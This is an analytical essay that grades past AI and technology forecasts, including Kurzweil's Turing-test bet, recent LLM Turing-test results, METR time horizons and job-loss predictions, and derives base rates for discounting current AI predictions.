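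The singularity is **not yet due**, but the calculation behind its date is already wrong. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as all human brains combined by the mid-2040s. At that price, spending a trillion dollars a year would add a billion times the computing power of all human brains each year. If computing power per dollar kept growing at the measured 30% a year, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy only about a third of the computing power of all human brains.

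A singularity could still happen in another way, for example if AI systems greatly speed up AI research. The definition may also shift. ZME Science reports a later version of the forecast, in which people will increase their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, perhaps using tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels.

### Machines that pass for human

In 2025 two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, ran the Turing test, which Kurzweil's first date depends on. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with undergraduates and online volunteers. In each of the 1,023 games, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, in separate windows, and then had to choose the human.

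The researchers told some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the results with and without these instructions. ELIZA, the oldest system tested, imitates conversation with simple rules from the 1960s.

| System | Judges chose it as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
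| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

If judges had guessed at random, each machine would have scored about 50%. GPT-4.5 scored well above that, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Much of its success came from the character it played, since the same model scored only 36% without one.

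Judges relied mostly on style and the flow of conversation, and only 12% of them tried questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. More time did not help them much. In a later experiment with 396 fifteen-minute games, judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time, while ELIZA's rate fell to 17%.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 27% of games when it played a character, and in 64% when it did not. His forecast is therefore **true but late**, by about 25 years.

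BT's claim that 95% of people would be unable to tell is harder to settle, because the experiment's result is a percentage of games, not of people. The result would have been the same if 27% of judges could always spot GPT-4.5 and the rest were always fooled. The entry gets only "partly true" for this reason and because the conversations were short.

Other tests show that the gap between machines and people is narrowing but has not closed on every task. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 comparisons on six tasks, including word association, image captions and estimating colors.

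### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the $20,000 wager. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor, 2002, *Bet 1*).

The rules are much stricter than the San Diego experiment. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, specifies three judges, one computer and three people who try to show that they are human. Each judge interviews all four for two hours each, so a single trial involves 24 hours of conversation. The computer must then meet two conditions:

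- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition is hard to meet, even for a computer that judges can't tell from the people at all. Such a computer would finish in the top two of four about half the time, and somewhat more often once ties are counted, so it could easily fail a trial.

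The bet is still open, and Kurzweil's claim is **not yet due**. Machines have passed a standard five-minute test, but the bet requires two hours with a determined judge. The computer would have to keep an invented life story consistent and hide how much it knows, since few people can discuss subjects as varied as tax law, Finnish grammar and topology. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus showed an 85% chance that a machine would pass under the bet's terms before 2030, on its question page *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

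Kurzweil did not claim a win in 2014, when newspapers reported that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. He talked to the chatbot, found it lacking and published the transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected many more dubious claims before a program really passed.

### Grading the skeptics

In July 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that launched their field. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) quotes the original proposal's conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". The organizers asked the audience when a machine would do this, and people answered with wireless voting devices. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the counts.

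| Earliest date for simulating every aspect of human intelligence | Votes | Share | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% | false |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% | not yet due |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% | not yet due |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% | not yet due |
| Never | 50 | 41% | not yet due |

Of the 123 voters, 100 (81%) expected it to take more than 50 years or never happen. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two cautions from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser: many of the voters were probably students, and some may have thought the question included consciousness. Answers to another question that day support the second caution, since only 14% thought scientists would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Many of those who answered "never" to the first question may therefore have had something other than thinking in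 mind.

Most of these skeptics can't be proved wrong yet. "Every aspect" is a very high standard, and a machine that proves theorems but can't tie a shoelace doesn't meet it. But "more than 50 years" means after 2056, and that prediction looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2006.

Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. He thought it far less likely that a machine could combine ideas in new ways with real imagination. He was right about the quiz show, which Watson won in 2011, but original mathematics by AI is strong evidence against his doubts about imagination. He could still win the bet if the judges can tell the machines from humans.

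The Slashdot skeptics' claims are easier to grade. One wrote that in more than forty years nobody had shown even the foundations on which to build AI. This is **false**: researchers had been training neural networks since the 1980s with essentially the same method used today. Another wrote that people would have to understand how minds work before they could build strong AI. At least for written reasoning, this is also **false**, because engineers built capable systems without a theory of the mind and still can't fully explain how those systems work.

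A third reader, David Stein, argued that a lack of understanding, not of computing power, was holding AI back, so nobody could predict a date. His argument holds up better. More computing power was a large part of what AI needed, but it also needed new designs, notably the transformer of 2017, and nobody on either side had a good way to predict when those would come.

### What AI can and can't do in late 2026

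METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a task takes a skilled person. Its "time horizon" is the length of task a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. METR now estimates that it doubles every 3.6 months.

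Mathematics is an even clearer case, because a proof is either right or wrong. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In December another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

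Physical work lags furthest behind, which is why BT's housework entries fail while its exam entries come true. In office work, reliability is still a problem. A model may complete 27-hour tasks only half the time, and METR's tasks are largely software problems whose answers are easy to check. Models also learn poorly on the job. A new employee improves over months of work, but a model usually needs notes or a new version trained by its developer to improve.

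### When to grade

The grading date can change the verdict on a whole set of forecasts. At the end of 2020, when the last of BT's entries fell due, 24 of the 45 usable grades would have been "false", compared with 15 today. Nine entries moved up in those six years, including those about exams, shopping agents and chatbots that pass for human. Most of the nine moved up because of language models.

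What "Computers will be as smart as people by 2015" predicts can still happen after the deadline, while "never" can only be proved false. An early grading date therefore favors skeptics, and a late one favors enthusiasts. A fair grader uses the same dates for both sides. It makes sense to grade each claim at its deadline and again a decade later, and report both results.

The grades should also weigh each delay against the length of the original forecast. BT expected AI to take seven years to pass a GCSE, and it took about eighteen. Pearson expected computers to take nine years to become as smart as people, and they took around twenty to get there even in written reasoning. Both took more than twice as long as forecast, but someone who concluded in 2015 that such machines were centuries away would have made a larger error.

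*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), published just before that deadline, examined five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, and Kurzweil's 1999 book. It found that experts were generally overconfident and judged AI dates poorly, which was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence at the time. Müller and Bostrom also noted that forecasters tended to put AI about 25 years away, no matter when they were asked.

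Kurzweil's 2029 roughly fits that pattern, since it was 27 years away when he made his bet in 2002. A reader in 2014 had good reason to dismiss it as another date set safely far in the future, yet it now looks like one of the better forecasts of its period. Since 2014, AI has more often surprised forecasters by arriving early. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the highly cited researchers put that date at 2050. AI can already do much more of the written part of those jobs than steady progress toward 2040 would suggest. Armstrong and his colleagues also called for greater uncertainty in all types of predictions, which applies to late dates as much as to early ones.

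## Which kinds of claim held up

The table sorts the 102 grades for popular forecasts from 2002 to 2007 by kind of claim. A figure is traceable if a reader can follow it back to a measurement or published calculation. A dash means the claim contains no figure. BT's entries on AI and robots appear as totals, except for its two robot counts.

| Claim | Source | Deadline | Kind | Figure traceable? | Grade |
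| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supercomputer outpaces a brain | "Did You Know?" | 2013 | trend | yes | true |
| $1,000 computer outpaces a brain | "Did You Know?" | 2023 | trend | yes | false |
| Speed of a $500 games machine | Brain | 2020 | trend | yes | true |
| Its memory and its storage (2 claims) | Brain | 2020 | trend | yes | false |
| 988 exabytes of information a year | IDC | 2010 | trend | yes | true |
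| 500 million more internet users | IDC | 2010 | trend | yes | true |
| New information exceeds storage | IDC | 2007 | trend | yes | true |
| 500 billion digital pictures a year | IDC | 2010 | trend | yes | cannot be scored |
| Numbers of domestic and industrial robots (2 claims) | BT | 2010 | trend | yes | true |
| Information doubles every 11 hours | IBM | 2010 | trend | no | false |
| Technical information doubles every 72 hours | "Did You Know?" | 2010 | trend | no | false |
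| Fiber capacity triples every six months | "Did You Know?" | 2026 | trend | no | false |
| $50 billion market for personal robots | Japanese Robot Association | 2025 | trend | no | false |
| Computers write news for each reader | *EPIC 2014* | 2014 | capability | – | true but late |
| Voice systems understand several languages | Brain | 2013 | capability | – | true |
| Voice systems are flawless | Brain | 2013 | capability | – | false |
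| Machines can handle nearly all retail transactions | Brain | 2016 | capability | – | partly true |
| Machine vision makes significant progress | Brain | 2023 | capability | – | true |
| Robots see, hear and move like people | Brain | 2025 | capability | – | partly true |
| Robots handle objects like people | Brain | 2025 | capability | – | false |
| Driving in traffic resists automation | Levy and Murnane | none | capability | – | false |
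| Computers match people at written reasoning | Pearson | 2015 | capability | – | true but late |
| Computers match people at everything | Pearson | 2015 | capability | – | false |
| Robots are more intelligent than people | Pearson | 2020 | capability | – | false |
| Robots are conscious | Pearson | 2020 | capability | – | cannot be scored |
| Computers write programs on request | Pearson | 2020 | capability | – | true but late |
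| 26 entries | BT | 2010–2020 | capability | no (1 figure) | 1 true, 7 true but late, 6 partly true, 6 false, 6 cannot be scored |
| Computers choose each reader's news | *EPIC 2014* | 2014 | adoption | – | true |
| Google gives everyone unlimited space | *EPIC 2014* | 2005 | adoption | – | partly true |
| Every child has the $500 games machine | Brain | 2020 | adoption | – | false |
| 50 to 100 million cheap laptops a year | "Did You Know?" | 2008 | adoption | no | false |
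| Every big-box retailer has automated checkouts | Brain | 2015 | adoption | – | partly true |
| Airliners without pilots; robots that stock shelves (2 claims) | Brain | 2015 | adoption | – | false |
| A robot in every South Korean home | South Korean government | 2013 | adoption | – | false |
| Robots nearly universal in daily life | Gates | none | adoption | – | cannot be scored |
| 16 entries | BT | 2010–2020 | adoption | no (2 figures) | 3 true, 2 true but late, 4 partly true, 6 false, 1 cannot be scored |
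| Changes to media companies and journalism (5 claims) | *EPIC 2014* | 2005–2014 | consequence | – | false |
| Half of first-year technical learning goes out of date | "Did You Know?" | third year of study | consequence | no | false |
| Top ten jobs are all new since 2004 | "Did You Know?" | 2010 | consequence | no | false |
| Pupils will do jobs that don't exist yet | "Did You Know?" | none | consequence | – | cannot be scored |
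| 3.3 million service jobs go abroad | Forrester | 2015 | consequence | yes | cannot be scored |
| Tens of millions more workers feel insecure | Blinder | none | consequence | yes | cannot be scored |
| Unemployment grows unstoppably | Brain | 2014 | consequence | – | false |
| Five million retail jobs disappear | Brain | 2016 | consequence | yes | false |
| Retailers lay off ten million workers | Brain | 2020 | consequence | yes | false |
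| Nobody needs human programmers | Pearson | 2020 | consequence | – | false |
| 9 entries | BT | 2012–2020 | consequence | – | 2 true, 1 true but late, 2 partly true, 3 false, 1 cannot be scored |

Whether a figure counts as traceable was sometimes a judgment call. BT named no source for its robot counts, but a United Nations survey had projected almost the same numbers in 2004, so they count. Brain's job totals also count because he started from census figures, although he chose the share of jobs that would disappear. The laptop figure doesn't count because it was a sales target.

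The table leaves out claims that are not yet due, statements about conditions at the time, forum comments and conference votes. It also leaves out the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, which have error rates instead of grades.

### What the counts support

| | Scored | True | True but late | Partly true | False | True on time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend | 14 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 50% |
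| Capability | 32 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 11 | 9% |
| Adoption | 23 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 17% |
| Consequence | 19 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 11% |
| **All claims** | 88 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 43 | 18% |
| Traceable figure | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 58% |
| Untraceable figure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0% |
| No figure | 66 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 29 | 14% |

Trend claims based on a measured series did best. Seven of the ten with a traceable figure came true on time, compared with none of the four without one. If traceability made no difference, all seven true claims would fall among those ten by chance only about 3.5% of the time. That calculation wrongly treats the claims as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the 3.5% figure suggests.

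How far ahead a claim looked seems to matter at least as much. Six of the ten traceable trend claims looked seven years ahead or less, and all six came true. The other four looked 17 years ahead, and only the one about the speed of Brain's games machine came true. So these claims don't show that measured trends are reliable over long periods.

Many capability claims came true late, as the individual cases suggested, but slightly more are still false. Only 9% came true on time, a lower share than for adoption claims. If late successes count, capability claims did better, with 41% having come true compared with 26% of adoption claims. "Mixed" overstates how well the adoption claims did, since nearly half are false.

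Consequence claims failed most often. Seven of those with a usable grade were about employment, and six of the seven are false. The exception, BT's claim that people would notice AI as a source of redundancy, required very little to happen. Every consequence claim that came even partly true is from BT's list, where many entries needed only a first case or a few people noticing something.

Nine of the ten forecasts with untraceable figures failed, whatever kind of claim they made. The tenth, BT's forecast of chatbots that 95% of people couldn't tell from humans, is partly true. Brain's forecast of job losses failed even though it used a traceable figure. He knew how many people worked in shops but had no data on how many of them machines would replace.

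### Why the kinds differ

A measured trend tells the forecaster how fast something is changing, and the causes of that change usually last a few years. Factories are already under construction, customers have budgets, and engineers know what the next product will be. A small error in the rate matters little at first. If a forecaster expects 60% growth a year and the real rate is 50%, the forecast is about 30% too high after four years but about three times the actual figure after 17.

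A claim that machines will be able to do something needs only one working machine to prove it, so it can still come true after its predicted date has passed. But the date may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, and past progress can't reliably predict when someone will have it.

Adoption also depends on price, rules, habits and competing products. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that people would have many lines at home by 2005. They bought mobile phones instead, which he had expected to spread even faster than they did.

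A consequence claim about jobs needs more than adoption to come true. Employers may use a machine to sell more instead of cutting staff, as McDonald's did with its kiosks, or they may give the same people different work. Even where a machine replaces workers, growing demand elsewhere can hide the loss in total employment. Five consequence claims from *EPIC 2014* failed for a different reason. They named particular companies and events, and the news business could have changed in many other ways.

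### What larger studies found

Researchers have tested much larger sets of forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared nine attributes of forecasts, including method, time horizon and field of technology. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project had 310 forecasts with verified outcomes, and an extension in 2012 raised that to 1,055.

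Only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on whether forecasts succeeded. Quantitative forecasts succeeded more often than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts more often than long-term ones. Fye and her colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that, by this rule, about 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

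Fye and colleagues also found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The capability and trend claims of the mid-2000s differed in a similar way. But the forecasts they studied were as likely to be too late as too early, whereas popular forecasters mostly erred by being too early, which is unsurprising given that many of them wanted to alarm or excite an audience.

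In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later tested whether the results held for long forecasts on other subjects. Mullins took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, verified 435 and analyzed 423 after removing outliers. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the least accurate. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. This can fit with the earlier result if accuracy falls during the first decade and then levels off.

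These studies can't prove that quantitative methods *cause* better forecasts. Forecasters use such methods where good data exist, and subjects with good data may be easier to predict. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, was also not satisfied with the study's comparison to random guessing. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* argues that most long-range forecasts have no useful baseline, so nobody can tell how hard they were to get right.

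### Why military forecasters scored 76%

Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy in 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The statements came from five sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of them, on a scale from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average score for the 81 statements was 0.76.

Much of the difference from Fye's 14% probably comes from how the forecasts were graded. Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if any technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, whether or not anyone bought it in large numbers. They chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before they deploy a new weapon. They also excluded vague statements and gave partial credit. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*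 (2025), they put the accuracy at 76% or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

Statements about information, such as sensors and command systems, also did better than those about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles, with averages of 0.87 and 0.65. Richard Albright found a similar gap in 100 forecasts for the year 2000, made in 1967 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Eight experts rated each forecast. Albright's 2002 paper, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

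In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) judged about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90 to 95% to come true, so they were far too confident, even though many of their forecasts were good.

Fye and her colleagues found that forecasts about robots and autonomous systems were also more accurate than average. Brain's robot forecasts fit this pattern poorly, perhaps because they depended on one machine being able to do nearly everything a person can.

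### Three science fiction writers

The best outside test of capability against consequence comes from Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who scored the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein in 2022. Their team searched 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction. They separated predictions about what technology could do from those about its interaction with the economy or culture. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Subtracting the pure technology predictions from the total leaves the others:

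| | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 11 of 15 correct (73%) | 12 of 37 correct (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 correct (51%) | 44 of 110 correct (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 correct (41%) | 5 of 26 correct (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 correct (51%) | 61 of 173 correct (35%) |

All three writers did better on claims about technology alone. These percentages exclude ambiguous cases and near misses. If we also exclude claims graded "partly true" and accept those that came true late, 54% of the mid-2000s capability claims came true, close to the writers' 51%, but only 18% of the consequence claims did.

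The comparison is loose because most of the writers' predictions had no date, so the scorers assigned dates based on each author's average. Luu, who graded Kurzweil at 7%, thinks the scoring was also too generous. Some predictions marked correct said only that something "may well" happen, and he would count near misses as wrong. Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong lowers the overall scores to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein.

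### One big idea or deep knowledge

Luu also compared how forecasters reason. He took well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, to avoid choosing them by their results, and graded those who had made enough clear predictions. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Dixon 10%. In his view, the futurists applied one or a few big ideas, such as Moore's law or quantum physics, to every subject without knowing much about most of them. They also rarely studied their own mistakes.

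Luu contrasted them with people who knew one field in detail. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right, most of them about the next five to ten years of software. Microsoft's executives gave no clear dates in their internal memos of the 1990s, but Luu thought they described remarkably well how important the web browser would become. They understood how the technologies worked and how one would affect another.

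This explanation fits the mid-2000s forecasts fairly well. IDC forecast only digital information and storage, and all three of its claims that could be scored were right. Brain used the growth of computing to predict changes in shops, airlines and the whole economy. Three of his 16 scored claims came true on time, and they were about processor speed, speech and vision. None of his claims about what businesses would do came fully true.

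But Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Nine predictions is also a very small sample. Deep knowledge is not enough by itself. Steve Ballmer had all of Microsoft's information when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. A forecaster can also get a perfect score by being cautious. The economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who had made extreme claims. That shows good judgment about when to bet, but would rarely give early warning of a major change.

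### How far to trust the counts

People remember the slides and essays of the mid-2000s because they were striking, and striking claims are probably less likely to come true. BT's list allows a partial check because it includes dull entries as well as famous ones. Its on-time rate is 18%, close to the 19% for all the other forecasts together, but only 33% of its scored entries are false, compared with 65% of the rest. Choosing famous claims may therefore exaggerate the share of outright failures, though BT's entries were also easier to satisfy.

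Many of the grades depend on one another, so the 88 scored claims contain much less information than 88 separate experiments would. Five of the ten traceable trend claims extend the growth of computing hardware, and three of those five come from Brain's single assumption about the next 20 years. The three true IDC claims come from one research project. Language models raised several of BT's grades, so the high number of late capability claims partly reflects a single breakthrough. *EPIC 2014* supplies five of the 14 false consequence claims, and without the film the share of consequence claims that are false falls from 74% to 64%.

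The sorting of claims into kinds is also debatable. A forecast of robot sales, for example, could count as an adoption claim instead of a trend claim, which would raise the trend claims' on-time rate from 50% to 54%. The grader also knew the outcomes, and that can influence how they split a sentence or interpret "significant progress". The grader split Pearson's forecast of computers as smart as people into written reasoning and the rest of intelligence, which produced one late success and one failure. A grader working in 2006 would have had little reason to make that split.

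A count of claims also leaves out technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the same gap in their study and consider a missed technology as serious as a false prediction. Few experts foresaw language models, for example, but the grades in the table don't reflect that omission.

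## How much to discount today's AI predictions

Only 18% of the scored claims from the mid-2000s came true on time, but it would be a mistake to give every new prediction about AI an 18% chance. The rate was 58% for claims with a traceable figure and zero for those with an untraceable one, and many capability claims came true after their deadlines. The right discount depends on the claim, and a reader can work it out in six steps:

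1. Decide whether the prediction is a trend, capability, adoption or consequence claim.
2. Find out where its number comes from, and choose a deadline and a yardstick.
3. Split it into the steps that must happen for it to come true.
4. Give each step a base rate, using only past cases in which the earlier steps had already happened.
5. Adjust each rate for current evidence, such as a machine that already works.
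6. Decide whether to lower the probability or move the date.

Leaving aside claims that were partly true, 21 of the mid-2000s capability claims missed their deadlines, and 10 of those have since come true. Of the 15 consequence claims that missed theirs, 1 has since come true. This suggests that a reader who doubts a capability claim should often expect it to come true later than predicted, but should mostly assign a lower probability to a doubtful consequence claim.

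### A base rate from a few cases

If four similar claims have all failed, a fifth still has some chance. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the 18th century, gives an estimate:

probability = (true + 1) / (total + 2)

For four failures and no successes, Laplace's formula gives a success rate of 1/6, or 17%. Laplace assumed that before we see any cases, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The formula averages all these rates, giving more weight to those that fit the cases better. Four failures in a row would happen 81% of the time at a 5% success rate, but only 0.2% of the time at 80%, so the 5% rate gets far more weight. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

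The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions, most of them for the following twelve months, and counts 33 as hits. Its raw hit rate is 47.8%, and the rule gives 47.9%.

The rule's main weakness is that it treats cases as independent. All five consequence claims in *EPIC 2014* were false. If we count them separately, the rule gives the next such claim a 14% chance of being true. But they belong to one story, and counting it as a single failure raises the chance to 33%. The same problem can make a forecaster look too good. If a forecaster made twenty correct predictions that all depended on the success of language models, the rule would give the next one a 95% chance counting them separately, but 67% counting them once.

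### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes how he and others expected this to happen. AI companies would keep improving their models until software agents could do office work. Then, almost overnight, employers would notice the savings. They would stop creating new jobs, stop replacing people who left, and finally replace the people who remained.

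Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so strictly his warning can't turn out false. Most readers surely took it as a forecast, and we can grade it as one in May 2030, at the end of the period he gave. We need to grade the unemployment claim separately. No agency counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", but the number of people aged 22 to 25 in office and professional occupations would be a reasonable substitute.

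Axios reports no measurement or model behind Amodei's figure of "half", so readers can't trace it to a source. Like Marshall Brain, Amodei wanted people to prepare, which gave him a reason to favor a large number and an early date. He also sells the technology, although he suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue that he said was not in his economic interest.

His claim requires that AI become able to do most of the work in these jobs, that employers use it for most of that work, and that they then employ half as many people. Applying the rule of succession to the number of claims that came true on time gives a probability of 12% for capability (3 of 32), 20% for adoption (4 of 23) and 14% for consequences (2 of 19). Multiplying the three gives 0.3% for the whole claim.

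That answer is far too low, partly because the capability step is now more than 12% likely. By METR's measurements, AI models already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and the deadline is more than three years away. If we give this step a 95% chance instead, the answer rises to 2.7%.

The other two rates are also too low, because they count some failures twice. For example, BT's claim that robots would do the housework counts as a failed adoption claim, but it failed because no robot could do the work. The adoption step should include only cases in which the technology worked. Outside BT's list there are about five: personalized news, online storage, cheap laptops, self-checkout, and home robots in South Korea. One of those claims came true on time, so the rule gives 29%.

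For the employment step, we can count only forecasts about machines that came into wide use. Brain's claim about five million retail jobs and Pearson's about human programmers both qualify, and both are false, so the rule gives 25%. That number comes mostly from the imaginary success the rule adds, because two cases are very little evidence.

| Method | Capability | Adoption | Employment effect | Whole claim |
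| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-time rates for all claims of each kind | 12% | 20% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Same, with capability nearly certain | 95% | 20% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Same, using only cases where the earlier step had happened | 95% | 29% | 25% | 7% |

Two simpler estimates serve as a check. The first is 8%, based on the ten scored claims with an untraceable figure, none of which came fully true. The second is 14%, based on consequence claims as a whole, without any splitting. So the old record suggests a chance of around 7 to 14%. Near-certainty about the capability step raises the estimate about eightfold, but it stays low because two uncertain steps remain. For Amodei's warning to be more likely than not to come true, each of those steps would need a probability of about 73%, if they are equally likely.

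### What has happened to jobs since

About a year and a half of Amodei's five years has passed. The US unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, and for it to reach 10%, nearly ten million more people would have to be unemployed. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Peter McCrory, who works for Amodei and disagrees with him about the timing. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among workers in less exposed jobs.

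McCrory's explanation is that AI is still very uneven. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database includes at least one task that Claude does not handle, and people with more expertise get better results from it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly distinguishes whole jobs from individual tasks, many of which AI may take over.

Young workers are a better test of the warning, because Amodei expected employers to stop hiring before they dismissed anyone. The evidence on them is less reassuring. McCrory found that hiring of young people for highly exposed jobs had slowed over the past year. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study of payroll records by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative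 to workers in less exposed ones.

If that decline continued at the same pace, it would reach about 22% in five years. That would be a serious loss for people starting their careers, but it is less than half of what Amodei described and applies only to the most exposed occupations. AI may not explain all of the decline, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

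According to Lichtenberg, McCrory also notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth through 2034 in occupations such as customer support, data entry and technical writing. Slower growth over a decade is much milder than the outcome Amodei described.

How much should this slow start lower the estimate? Amodei expected a sudden change, so a quiet first 18 months is weaker evidence against him than it would be against someone who forecast a steady decline. Suppose we would see such a start 60% of the time if his claim were going to come true, and 98% of the time if it were not. Starting from 7%, the new probability is

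(0.07 × 0.60) / (0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.98) = 4%

The 60% and 98% are judgments, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Even if the chance of so quiet a start before such large losses were only 30%, the answer would be about 2%.

This low probability applies only to the loss of half the jobs. The smaller claim that AI will noticeably reduce entry-level hiring in some exposed occupations already looks more likely true than false. Amodei's position has since shifted, so a grader should keep to what he said in May 2025. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become far more productive. A month later he argued that lasting job losses might be an "intrinsic property" of the technology.

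### Why one discount for everything fails

A reader who applied the same low rate to predictions about AI's abilities would have done very badly in the past two years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

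| Who | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers (median) | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most members of a forecasting panel | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
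| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

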